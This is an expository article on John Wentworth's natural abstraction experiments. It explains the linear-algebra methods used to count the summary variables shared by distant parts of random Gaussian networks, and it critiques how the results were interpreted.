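# Low-rank structure between distant parts of simulated systems and neural networks: the natural abstraction experiments

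## What the experiments set out to measure

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most physical systems affect distant things only through a few quantities, that these quantities are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), set out to test it in 2021. Over the following years, he and a few others examined random networks, simulated particles and small trained neural networks, and tried to count how many numbers one part of a system shares with a distant part. They published most of this work as forum posts and comment threads, some of which describe a single run of a script.

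A wooden chair is a simple example. A cubic centimetre of wood in one leg and another at the top of the backrest each contain more than $10^{22}$ atoms. A full description of the leg chunk would list the position and velocity of every atom in it. How many of those numbers, or combinations of them, matter for predicting the backrest chunk? The leg chunk's location and orientation matter a great deal because the chair is stiff. Its temperature might matter a little, and the jiggling of any particular atom makes no practical difference. So the answer is probably closer to ten than to $10^{22}$.

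In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth used the water bottle next to him as an example. The bottle contains about a mole of particles, but six numbers specify its position and orientation. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the lid could be open or closed. Wentworth granted a few more dimensions for the lid and put the total in the single digits or low double digits. These numbers are an example of a summary, which is a small set of quantities, computed from one part of a system, that carries all or nearly all of that part's information about a distant part.

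Physics gives reasons to expect short summaries. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), a post of 6 April on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a resistor in an electronic circuit. The resistor's molecules move in very complicated ways, but noise in the intervening material wipes out nearly all trace of that motion before it reaches the far side of the circuit, leaving the relation between voltage and current. A gear is also a vast number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. When balls bounce in a sealed box, chaos (the exponential growth of small differences in the starting state) destroys all information except the energy, the number of balls and the volume.

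### Three claims, and an experiment for each

Wentworth became interested in natural abstraction through a problem about human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the quantum state of the world. Anyone who wants an AI system to respect what people care about therefore needs to be able to say what a tree is in terms the system shares. This is far easier if the system's concepts match human ones, and researchers who look inside a neural network then have some hope of recognising what they find. Wentworth told AXRP that a good account of abstraction would also shrink the space of values a machine might have to consider, because the machine could ignore preferences about quantum field fluctuations and focus on macroscopic things.

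He also had an argument from child development. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that, on his rough estimate, a learner with no prior leanings would need two to the power of a million examples. He argued that babies must therefore start with some idea of which groupings are candidates for a word, and that natural abstractions would explain where that idea comes from. This is a good argument that learners need strong prior leanings, but a weaker one that the leanings come from natural abstractions, since they could also come from the way human brains happen to have evolved.

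*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims and attaches a type of experiment to each:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much lower-dimensional than the system itself can hold the information that is relevant far away. To test this, simulate something realistic in low-level detail and see whether the information at a distance is low-dimensional.
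2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language. To test this, run the same sort of simulation and see whether the information at a distance yields abstractions a person would recognise.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. To test this, train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, and look for them inside the trained system.

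Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He thought convergence was more mathematical and required finding the right theorems, with experiments as a guide. His long-term aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and outputs them in a standard format. He planned at least six months of work, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund.

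The measurements that Wentworth and others later made are direct evidence only about abstractability. They count the numbers that two parts of a system share. A count of three supports abstractability, but people may not have a word for any of the three quantities, and a network with randomly drawn connections has no human concepts to compare them with. The count also doesn't show what a trained system would learn about its environment. In a 2022 interview with AXRP, Wentworth was asked which kinds of agent would converge, and he said his mathematics did not yet address the question. Later work on it has relied on theorems. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions with different internal variables, and gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its variables are a function of the other's.

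Even for abstractability, the 2021 introduction gave no threshold for "much lower-dimensional". Replacing a hundred numbers with seven would seem to qualify, but it is unclear whether replacing them with fifty would.

### Why the first attempts were linear

Let $X$ be the variables in one neighbourhood, a cluster of nearby variables treated as a single part of the system, and let $Y$ be the variables in a distant neighbourhood. Two states of $X$ are equivalent for predicting $Y$ if they lead to the same distribution $P[Y \mid X]$. A perfect summary of $X$ distinguishes states that lead to different distributions and discards all other distinctions.

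Finding that summary by brute force means averaging over everything that could have happened in between. If a hundred on/off variables lie between the neighbourhoods, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations to add up. With continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per noise variable. *Computing Natural Abstractions*, which Wentworth posted on 15 April 2021, describes the general problem as #P-hard. This means it is at least as difficult as any problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist. Problems in the better-known class NP ask only whether a solution exists. Wentworth gave no proof or citation, but the claim is plausible because calculating exact probabilities in a general Bayes net (a graph of random variables in which each depends directly only on its "parents") is a textbook #P-hard problem, and the comparison he described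 seems to need such probabilities. He added that the problem may not be hard in typical cases, but that one should expect to approximate from the start.

Wentworth chose a linear, Gaussian approximation, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise. The integrals then reduce to standard matrix operations, which a computer can carry out on tens of thousands of variables. He expected such a model to work well wherever the dynamics are smooth and the uncertainty is small. He had in mind a solid object in a heat bath, where each small chunk pulls elastically on its neighbours and thermal noise moves them all at random. In his first trial, two neighbourhoods, each with more than a hundred variables, shared at most about seven numbers' worth of information.

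### Rank as a count of summary variables

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[A,B] = E\big[(A-E[A])(B-E[B])\big]$$

The covariance of two variables is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they are independent. The cross-covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}[X,Y]$ is the table of covariances between each variable in $X$ and each variable in $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables, the table has 109 rows and 129 columns.

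Most of those 14,061 entries may be nonzero even if very little passes between the neighbourhoods. The singular value decomposition (SVD) brings out the simpler structure underneath. It rewrites any matrix $C$ as a sum of elementary pieces,

$$C = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\mathsf T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\mathsf T} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where each $u_i$ is a direction in the space of $X$, that is, a weighted combination of its variables, and each $v_i$ is a matching direction in the space of $Y$. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each pairing, and the whole list from largest to smallest is the singular value spectrum. Keeping only the first $k$ pieces gives the closest approximation to $C$ that $k$ pieces can achieve.

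The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. On a computer, rounding errors turn zeros into tiny nonzero numbers, so in practice one chooses a cutoff and counts the singular values above it. This count is the numerical rank, and it depends on the cutoff chosen. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits. Wentworth remarked in *Computing Natural Abstractions* that an SVD commonly loses half of that precision, so he distrusted any singular value smaller than about $10^{-8}$ times the largest.

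For jointly Gaussian variables the exact rank of the cross-covariance matrix equals the number of linear summary variables one needs. Write $\Sigma_{XX}$ for the covariances within $X$ (and assume that this matrix has an inverse), $\Sigma_{YY}$ for those within $Y$, $\Sigma_{XY}$ for the cross-covariance matrix and $\Sigma_{YX}$ for its transpose. Once someone observes $X = x$, the distribution of $Y$ is still Gaussian, with mean

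$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \mu_Y + \Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu_X)$$

and with a covariance, $\Sigma_{YY} - \Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}$, in which $x$ does not appear. The observation therefore affects the forecast of $Y$ only through the product $\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}x$. If $\Sigma_{YX}$ has rank $k$, then $k$ weighted combinations of the entries of $x$ determine that product, and no set of $k-1$ combinations can. Outside the Gaussian case the argument breaks down, since two variables can have zero covariance and still depend on each other strongly.

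Wentworth took the weights for the combinations directly from the left singular vectors $u_i$. The formula for the mean has an extra factor, $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$, so the correct weights are $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}u_i$. The two sets of weights generally differ when variables inside $X$ covary, as neighbours in a network normally do, but the number of combinations is the same either way.

### One messenger between two groups

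A small example makes the rank concrete. Let $X$ consist of three independent variables, each with variance 1. They influence a single messenger variable,

$$M = X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3 + \text{noise},$$

and the messenger influences three variables in $Y$:

$$Y_1 = 2M + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_2 = M + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_3 = -2M + \text{noise}.$$

All the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and $X$ has no other route to $Y$. The covariance of $X_i$ with $Y_j$ is then the weight of $X_i$ in $M$ times the weight of $M$ in $Y_j$:

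$$\mathrm{Cov}[X,Y] = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1 & -2\\ 4 & 2 & -4\\ 4 & 2 & -4\end{pmatrix}$$

All nine entries are nonzero, so every variable in $X$ covaries with every variable in $Y$, but each row is a multiple of $(2, 1, -2)$. The matrix is therefore an outer product, a column times a row, so it has rank 1. Its singular values are 9, 0 and 0. Forecasting $Y$ requires only the sum $X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3$, not the three separate values in $X$.

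With $k$ messengers instead of one, the cross-covariance matrix is a sum of $k$ outer products, so its rank is at most $k$ however large the two neighbourhoods are. For example, if three messengers connect two neighbourhoods of a thousand variables each, the matrix has at most three nonzero singular values.

### From singular values to information

The 9 in the example has no meaning by itself. If someone recorded $Y$ in units a thousand times smaller, it would become 9,000, although nothing about the relationship had changed. Canonical correlations remove this dependence on scale. The first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$, is the highest correlation that any weighted combination of $X$ can have with any weighted combination of $Y$. The next one, $\rho_2$, is the highest that remains among combinations uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. To compute them, one takes the singular values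 of the rescaled matrix

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

Rescaling by invertible matrices does not change the rank, so there are as many nonzero canonical correlations as nonzero singular values of $\mathrm{Cov}[X,Y]$. The relative sizes of the canonical correlations can be quite different from those of the singular values.

For Gaussian variables these correlations give the mutual information between the neighbourhoods, which is the average amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

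$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \log\left(1-\rho_i^2\right)$$

The formula is this simple because the rescaling splits the two neighbourhoods into independent pairs, made up of one combination from each side, so the pairs' contributions add. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. A canonical correlation of 0.1 contributes about 0.007 bits, one of 0.9 about 1.2 bits, and one of 0.99 about 2.8 bits.

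In the messenger example, the best combination on the $X$ side is $X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3$, and the best on the $Y$ side is $2Y_1 + Y_2 - 2Y_3$. Their correlation is $\sqrt{81/91}$, or about 0.943, which gives 1.59 bits. Removing all the noise on the $Y$ side would raise the total only to 1.66 bits, because the messenger itself is noisy.

### From covariances to derivatives

Covariances suit a network of random variables. For a physics simulation that computes a later state $x_t = f(x_0)$ from a starting state $x_0$, the Jacobian $J$ is often easier to work with. This is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$.

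Suppose that the starting state is uncertain by a small amount, $x_0 = \mu + \varepsilon$, where the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the uncertainty is small enough, one can replace $f$ by its best linear approximation around $\mu$, a step known as linearization: $x_t \approx f(\mu) + J\varepsilon$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x_0, x_t] \approx E\big[\varepsilon\,(J\varepsilon)^{\mathsf T}\big] = E\big[\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\mathsf T}\big]J^{\mathsf T} = s^2 J^{\mathsf T}.$$

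The cross-covariance matrix is the transpose of the Jacobian multiplied by $s^2$, so the two matrices have the same rank and their singular values differ only by that factor. A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* suggested that the Jacobian is exactly the cross-covariance matrix between a normally distributed input and its image. This is nearly right, but if the starting uncertainty has a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the cross-covariance is $\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}$, and its singular values need not be proportional to those of the Jacobian unless $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity.

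The singular values of a deterministic simulation's Jacobian can be related to information only if the outputs are measured with some error. Without error, an observer could recover even the faintest effect of the starting state perfectly, and every nonzero canonical correlation would equal 1. If each output has an independent Gaussian error of variance $\tau^2$, and the starting uncertainty is Gaussian with variance $s^2$ in every direction, a singular value $\sigma_i$ contributes $\tfrac12\log(1+s^2\sigma_i^2/\tau^2)$ to the mutual information. Singular values well below $\tau/s$ then contribute almost nothing, so the cutoff in a numerical rank has a physical meaning.

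The Jacobian also connects to summaries by a route that needs no probability. Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, supposed that one can compute the outputs in two steps, first boiling the input down to $k$ numbers $h(x)$ and then calculating everything else from those, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. If both steps are differentiable, the chain rule gives

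$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x},$$

and since the product passes through a space of only $k$ dimensions, its rank is at most $k$. A smooth short summary therefore forces a low-rank Jacobian, and a Jacobian of high exact rank rules such a summary out. The reverse inference is less safe, because a Jacobian describes the system near one state only, and the few directions that matter there may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. Wentworth expected the method to fail for discrete systems, which have no derivatives to take, and for chaotic ones, in which the derivatives typically diverge.

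## The 2021 experiment on a random Gaussian network

The plan in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* was to develop algorithms before running experiments. Checking whether distant parts of a realistic simulation share only a few numbers requires a practical way to find those numbers, even if it is approximate and works on a limited range of systems. Wentworth first tried such a method in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, on a random network of 50,000 Gaussian variables. The post is short, and nearly all of its figures come from a single run of his script.

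LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, dates the post on this experiment to 15 April 2021, nine days after the plan. Wentworth told commenters that he had run the experiment two or three weeks earlier, before he published the plan, and that a talk he gave in December already had all the ideas in it. He had "pretty strongly" expected the method to work. In a September progress update that shares the plan's main title, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he recalled having "a working proof-of-concept for linear systems" when the project began. He therefore already knew that the simplest version had succeeded when he set out his tests in the April plan, so the result did not confirm a prediction made there.

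### How the network works

Wentworth wanted most pairs of variables to be far apart, as most pairs of things in physical space are, so he used a Delaunay triangulation of points in a plane. This joins the points into triangles so that no point falls inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The edges therefore connect nearby points, and two points that are far apart on the plane are also many edges apart. With 50,000 points, crossing the network takes on the order of two hundred steps. Each edge is an arrow from a parent to a child, and the arrows never form a loop.

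Every point carries one variable, which follows the linear Gaussian rule:

$$z_i = \sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{parents}(i)} w_{ij}\,z_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Wentworth drew the weights $w_{ij}$ at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. The noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ all have the same variance $s^2$.

If $W$ is the matrix of all the weights, the whole network is $z = Wz + \varepsilon$, which rearranges to $z = (I-W)^{-1}\varepsilon$. The covariance matrix of all the variables is then

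$$\mathrm{Cov}[z] = s^2\,(I-W)^{-1}(I-W)^{-\mathsf T}.$$

Because the arrows never loop, the inverse equals the finite sum $I + W + W^2 + \dots$. Its entry for nodes $i$ and $k$ is the sum, over all chains of arrows from $k$ to $i$, of the product of each chain's weights. Two distant variables therefore covary only if some node's noise reaches both, either because one is downstream of the other or because they have a common ancestor.

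The post gives no value for $s^2$, which only scales every covariance by the same factor. Doubling it would double all the singular values but leave their ratios, the rank and the summary directions unchanged.

The full covariance matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, but the experiment needs only the small block that relates two neighbourhoods. Standard methods for sparse matrices (those with mostly zero entries) can compute that block without writing out the rest.

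### The singular values

Wentworth's script picked three random neighbourhoods of about 110 nodes each (the first had 109 and the second 129). He computed the cross-covariance matrices between neighbourhoods 1 and 2 and between neighbourhoods 1 and 3, and printed the ten largest singular values of each. The table shows the rounded values and their ratios to the largest value in the same list.

| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Relative to largest | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Relative to largest |
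|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.99\times10^{5}$ | 1 | $7.50\times10^{11}$ | 1 |
| 2 | 122 | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | $5.88\times10^{10}$ | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.192 | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | $2.51\times10^{8}$ | $3.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 4 | $1.03\times10^{-3}$ | $1.7\times10^{-9}$ | 2,240 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ |
| 5 | $2.02\times10^{-4}$ | $3.4\times10^{-10}$ | 14.6 | $1.9\times10^{-11}$ |
| 6 | $1.06\times10^{-5}$ | $1.8\times10^{-11}$ | 2.53 | $3.4\times10^{-12}$ |
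| 7 | $5.35\times10^{-6}$ | $8.9\times10^{-12}$ | 0.102 | $1.4\times10^{-13}$ |
| 8 | $4.95\times10^{-10}$ | $8.3\times10^{-16}$ | 0.0180 | $2.4\times10^{-14}$ |
| 9 | $2.56\times10^{-10}$ | $4.3\times10^{-16}$ | $5.90\times10^{-4}$ | $7.9\times10^{-16}$ |
| 10 | $2.17\times10^{-10}$ | $3.6\times10^{-16}$ | $3.52\times10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-16}$ |

For neighbourhoods 1 and 2, Wentworth concluded that at most seven singular values were nonzero and that the real number was "probably more like 3". The limit of seven comes from the precision of double-precision arithmetic. The eighth value is less than $10^{-15}$ of the first, so it could easily be a rounding error, while the seventh is some ten thousand times larger than the eighth. The estimate of three comes from a stricter cutoff of $10^{-8}$ of the first value, which allows for an SVD that loses half its precision. Only three values exceed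 that cutoff, which is about 0.006 for these neighbourhoods. Wentworth used the same reasoning for neighbourhoods 1 and 3 and found at most eight nonzero values, and again probably about three.

The stricter cutoff may be too cautious. Standard SVD routines usually compute each singular value with an error of only a small multiple of $10^{-16}$ times the largest value. Losing half the digits is typical of shortcuts that first multiply the matrix by its transpose. The fourth to seventh values in the first list could therefore be real features of the network, unless the script introduced errors earlier, when it computed the covariances.

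The count of three also depends less on the choice of cutoff for one pair than for the other. Between neighbourhoods 1 and 3, the fourth value is about 110,000 times smaller than the third, so any relative cutoff between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$ gives three. Between neighbourhoods 1 and 2, there is no such drop. A cutoff of $10^{-6}$ would give two, and a cutoff of $10^{-3}$ would give one. Still, even seven is very small compared with the 109 variables in the smaller neighbourhood.

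Wentworth wrote that other runs usually looked similar, with summaries of two, four or five variables instead of three. The main failures came when the random number generator picked neighbourhoods that overlapped or were very close together. He did not say how many runs he did or tally the results.

### The view from a second neighbourhood

A short summary is more interesting if different distant observers can use the same one. Temperature is useful partly because the same number helps to predict a thermometer's reading, the melting of an ice cube and a person's comfort. Wentworth could do a simple test of whether this held in the network, because he had two separate calculations of which combinations of neighbourhood 1's variables mattered elsewhere.

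He correlated each singular vector on the neighbourhood 1 side of one decomposition with each one on the same side of the other. The first two matched almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.996. Two unrelated random directions in 109 dimensions would typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in magnitude. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest looked like noise. He took this to mean that three variables could probably capture all the information in neighbourhood 1 relevant to either of the other two neighbourhoods, and that two of the three were the same in both cases.

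Part of this agreement may have another explanation. The cross-covariance matrix equals $\Sigma_{XX}A^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ holds the coefficients for predicting the distant variables $Y$ from $X$. If $X$ varies far more along a couple of directions than along all the others, the factor $\Sigma_{XX}$ pulls the leading singular vectors towards those directions for almost any $Y$. Two distant neighbourhoods would then seem to depend on the same few combinations of variables in $X$ partly because those combinations are very noisy.

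A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* asked whether principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a single set of variables varies most, would give the same answer when applied to the neighbourhood alone. They guessed that the results would be highly correlated. They expected the leading variable to be a sort of average over the neighbourhood and the next to be a difference between its top and its bottom, with some adjustment for the arbitrary signs of the weights.

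Wentworth thought that PCA on a neighbourhood should roughly recover the natural abstractions if the neighbourhood was large enough to contain several far-apart chunks. Noise wipes out most information even inside such a neighbourhood, so the information that many of its parts share is also the information likely to travel beyond it. The commenter was more interested in small neighbourhoods, where they expected PCA to mix the externally relevant summary with internal dynamics invisible from outside. They suggested comparing the number of dimensions obtained with each method, but neither of them reported doing so. The comparison would have needed only the covariances within neighbourhood 1, and it would have shown how much of the .996 was about information at a distance.

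### Is the summary just the boundary?

Information from inside a neighbourhood can reach the far side of the network only by crossing the neighbourhood's edge. The variables along the edge therefore form a Markov blanket, meaning that once their values are known, the variables inside are independent of those outside. (Strictly, the blanket must also include any inside node that shares a child with an outside node, because observing the child makes its parents dependent on each other.) The same boundary therefore summarises the neighbourhood whichever distant region one is trying to predict. Wentworth asked whether his method had simply rediscovered this boundary.

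The boundary looked too big for that. In a regular triangular grid, a neighbourhood that extends five steps from its centre contains 91 nodes, 30 of them on the rim, and Wentworth's irregular neighbourhoods were slightly larger. To test this more directly, he fixed the central node, widened the neighbourhood step by step, and plotted the numbers of boundary and summary variables at each radius. In a typical run, the boundary kept growing while the size of the summary stayed flat.

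This is good evidence that geometry alone doesn't explain the low count. If each boundary variable carried separate information to the distant region, the summary would grow with the boundary. Instead, most of the boundary's information is lost, or merges into a few combinations, before it gets there. However, the test depends on the same cutoff for what counts as nonzero, and Wentworth showed only one run.

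A "note to self" in the comments says that the summary's dimension seems basically constant as the neighbourhood grows, and that a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem probably applies. The original theorem covers repeated independent observations. Under some technical conditions, a fixed number of summary statistics can remain sufficient for ever larger samples only if the underlying distribution belongs to the exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth spent a couple of months that year generalizing the theorem, hoping it would narrow down the distributions an algorithm for natural abstractions has to represent.

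### A graph in which nothing is far away

Wentworth noted that two of his choices might not generalize, even to other sparse linear networks. One was the flat graph. Mathematicians most often use Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected. Distances in these graphs are very short, because the number of nodes within reach multiplies with each step. In one with 50,000 nodes and six neighbours per node, a typical pair is about six steps apart. A neighbourhood of a hundred or so nodes extends two or three steps from its centre, so two such neighbourhoods are almost always close together.

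He expected little from the method on these graphs and was surprised at how well it worked. The summaries stayed small even though the neighbourhoods were nearly touching, at about 10 or 12 variables compared with 2 to 4 for the flat graph. But alignment between vantage points was "hit-and-miss", so the summaries did not reliably contain the same variables. Agreement between vantage points is the part of the result that most resembles a shared concept, and it seems to depend on the neighbourhoods being far apart.

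Wentworth did not think this counted against the hypothesis, because he considered Erdős–Rényi graphs a poor model of the physical world. Space and time make it hard for large numbers of variables to interact in only a few causal steps, and their interactions usually pass through local intermediaries. He argued that even social networks and cells' regulatory networks, which come closest to Erdős–Rényi graphs, have much more local structure, such as clusters of friends and biochemical modules.

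A commenter asked whether Wentworth had checked higher dimensions, because if one direction in the flat graph stands for space and the other for time, streams of information have no room to cross. Wentworth had not reported any such run. He answered that Erdős–Rényi graphs naturally embed in quite high dimensions, so the method should work at least as well in two or three dimensions of space as it did on those graphs. This is a sensible expectation, but a three-dimensional mesh would have more closely matched the solid objects that motivated the model.

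### Weights at the border between two regimes

The other choice was the variance of the weights. When the weights are small, their product along a long chain of arrows vanishes, and noise wipes out all information over a distance. When they are large, influences grow as they travel until one combination of variables dominates the entire system, which Wentworth called "one giant principal component". Both regimes guarantee a short summary for uninteresting reasons, since there is either nothing to summarize or a single number that summarizes nearly everything. Wentworth said he chose a variance of 2/3 to sit at the boundary between them, where something more complicated could happen, and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere.

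The post does not show how he located the boundary, and a rough calculation puts it elsewhere. A node in a large flat triangulation has just under six neighbours on average, and so just under three parents. Because the weights are independent and average zero (assuming that he centred them there), the expected variance of a node with three parents is

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\big] = s^2 + 3\times\tfrac23\times \bar V = s^2 + 2\bar V,$$

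where $\bar V$ is the average expected variance of its parents. The expected variance therefore roughly doubles with each step along the arrows, and it would stop growing only if the weights had a variance of about 1/3. This does not prove that Wentworth was wrong, since a few nodes with exceptionally strong chains behind them can dominate an average while typical nodes grow much more slowly. The border for typical nodes could be nearer to 2/3.

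The printed singular values look like those of a network with a good deal of growth. If the noise variance was around 1, a largest value of $7.5\times10^{11}$ means that influences were amplified enormously along the way. Between neighbourhoods 1 and 2, the largest value is also about 4,900 times the second, which is close to having one giant component. The post doesn't include a run at several variances, with the summary size and the alignment plotted against each, which would have settled whether the short summaries came from being at the border or past it.

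### What Wentworth concluded, and where he hoped to use it

He concluded, "Our 2D-embedded linear-Gaussian world abstracts well." A handful of variables usually captured all the information one neighbourhood contained about a distant one, and roughly the same handful worked for different distant neighbourhoods. Whether the singular values alone can support so strong a conclusion depends on how much information the small ones represent.

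He mainly wanted to use the network to find theoretical ideas that would still hold outside the linear, Gaussian case. In particular, he wanted a data structure that could represent all the abstractions of an environment together, and general conditions under which a model trained on that environment would learn them. The experiment did not include a trained model, so it could offer only hints about those conditions.

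Commenters named some features of the real world that the network lacks. One commenter pointed to optimization. A thermostat or an animal keeps certain quantities under control by adjusting many parts of a system together, and randomly drawn weights are unlikely to produce such "conspiracies". Wentworth expected an optimizer to make information about its objective available wherever it is needed, which would make the objective a natural abstraction, but he said he had not worked out all the mathematics. The commenter also suggested repeating the causal structure over time or space. In Wentworth's network, each variable takes a single value, and nothing feeds back on itself.

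He also proposed two direct uses, the first of which was the automatic discovery of abstractions in physical systems. He expected the method to work without changes where noise is small and the dynamics are not chaotic, because the covariances it computes between far-apart groups of variables would probably have low rank. He said that in practice this mostly means the system needs some friction in most of the ways it can move. A bridge settling under a load might meet this condition, but a box of bouncing balls would not.

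The second was a tool for looking inside machine learning models. He thought the range of suitable models would be fairly narrow. A linear or quadratic approximation would have to describe the model very well (a quadratic one makes the gradient linear). The variables should ideally be Gaussian, and the model's computational graph should be large and deep enough for most groups of variables to lie far apart. He thought the method might be a very powerful transparency tool for such models, though he stressed that this was hypothetical.

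One commenter, who had been thinking about a similar tool, saw a way around the first condition. Neural networks are nonlinear but differentiable, so one can compute a network's Jacobian at a particular input and look for groups of neurons that respond to different properties of that input. The commenter hoped to identify a network's modules this way, show users what each module does, and perhaps train networks to be more modular. Wentworth was curious whether this would work in practice. He was sure it could not always work, because it tackled the part of the problem that is #P-hard in general, but he thought it would solve a lot of problems if it usually worked.

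### The same numbers in a talk

In May 2021 Wentworth presented the result at an online summit that brought AI safety researchers together with specialists in applied category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures relate and combine (Topos Institute, *Finding the Right Abstractions*, 2021). According to Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, the summit grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and met two days a week for three weeks. Hirsh's short paragraph on the lecture covers Wentworth's definition of abstraction but does not mention the network.

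The slides, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, do include it. They list five singular values, starting with 5.98e+05 and 1.21e+02. These are the first five for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 with the later digits cut off, so they come from the same run and are not a replication. The slides also label a comparison of singular vectors "1-2 vs 2-3". In the April post, Wentworth compared the decomposition for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 with the one for 1 and 3, because he was looking at two views of neighbourhood 1. The label may be a mistake, or he may have made a second comparison centred on neighbourhood 2.

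On his closing slide, he made a broader claim than the one in the post, presenting it as an empirical finding that one can pick chunks of the world so that the summaries between them are low-dimensional. The talk's other examples were billiard balls, electronic circuits and a pencil, where the case for a short summary rests on familiar physics. The random network was the only system in the slides for which he gave measured singular values.

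## What a fast drop in singular values can and cannot show

Wentworth concluded from a list of singular values that a handful of variables carries all the information between distant neighbourhoods. He treated the smallest singular values as zero and judged how much the others matter by their size. Neither step is reliable in general, but for one of his two pairs of neighbourhoods, a different argument gives almost the same number of variables.

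### How many routes connect two neighbourhoods

The arrows of a network limit the exact rank of a cross-covariance matrix, whatever the weights. *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) gives the exact limit. Its theorem covers any loop-free network in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise, so it applies to Wentworth's.

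The theorem describes the connections between two neighbourhoods as treks. A trek is a pair of directed paths that start at the same node, with one path ending in $X$ and the other in $Y$. Either path may have no steps, so a single arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is also a trek. The covariance of two variables is a sum over all treks between them. Each trek contributes the noise variance of its starting node times the weights along both paths.

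Now suppose that one set of nodes, $C_X$, blocks paths on their way to $X$, and another set, $C_Y$, blocks paths on their way to $Y$. The two sets separate the neighbourhoods if every trek meets $C_X$ on its $X$ side or $C_Y$ on its $Y$ side. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{rank}\,\mathrm{Cov}[X,Y] \;\le\; \min\big(|C_X| + |C_Y|\big),$$

where the minimum runs over all separating pairs of sets, and that the two sides are equal for generic weights. "Generic" means that the exceptions all satisfy an additional polynomial equation. Weights drawn independently from a normal distribution have zero probability of doing that. Giving every node the same noise variance, as Wentworth did, makes no difference, because a change of units can equalise any set of noise variances without altering a rank.

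In the earlier example with one messenger, every path into $Y$ goes through the messenger, so the rank is 1. Every two-by-two block of that matrix therefore has a determinant of zero. In the top left corner, for example, $2\times2 - 1\times4 = 0$. Long before the natural abstraction experiments, statisticians used such vanishing determinants to look for hidden common causes, in a program called TETRAD. Sometimes one node has to be in both sets, because it passes one influence towards $X$ and a different one towards $Y$. In such a graph, which Sullivant and colleagues call a spider, all treks go through a single node, but the rank can be 2.

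The proof uses Menger's theorem to show that the smallest blocking set is as large as the largest collection of treks that don't meet on the same side. The exact rank is therefore the number of separate routes, and a broad sheet of triangles usually has many. The rim of one of Wentworth's neighbourhoods contains about 33 nodes. Putting all 33 in both sets would block every trek, so the rank is at most 66. The true minimum may be much lower, depending on the directions of the arrows, which the 2021 post does not describe. But for the exact rank to be three, three blocking positions would have to cut off every trek across the sheet.

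The exact rank is therefore probably well above the three to seven that Wentworth counted. His finding concerns effective rank, the number of singular values large enough to matter. Someone with the graph could find the exact rank without rounding errors by running a standard maximum-flow algorithm on the arrows alone. This would also clarify his test with growing neighbourhoods, in which the summary stayed about the same size while the boundary grew, since the exact rank may well have grown too.

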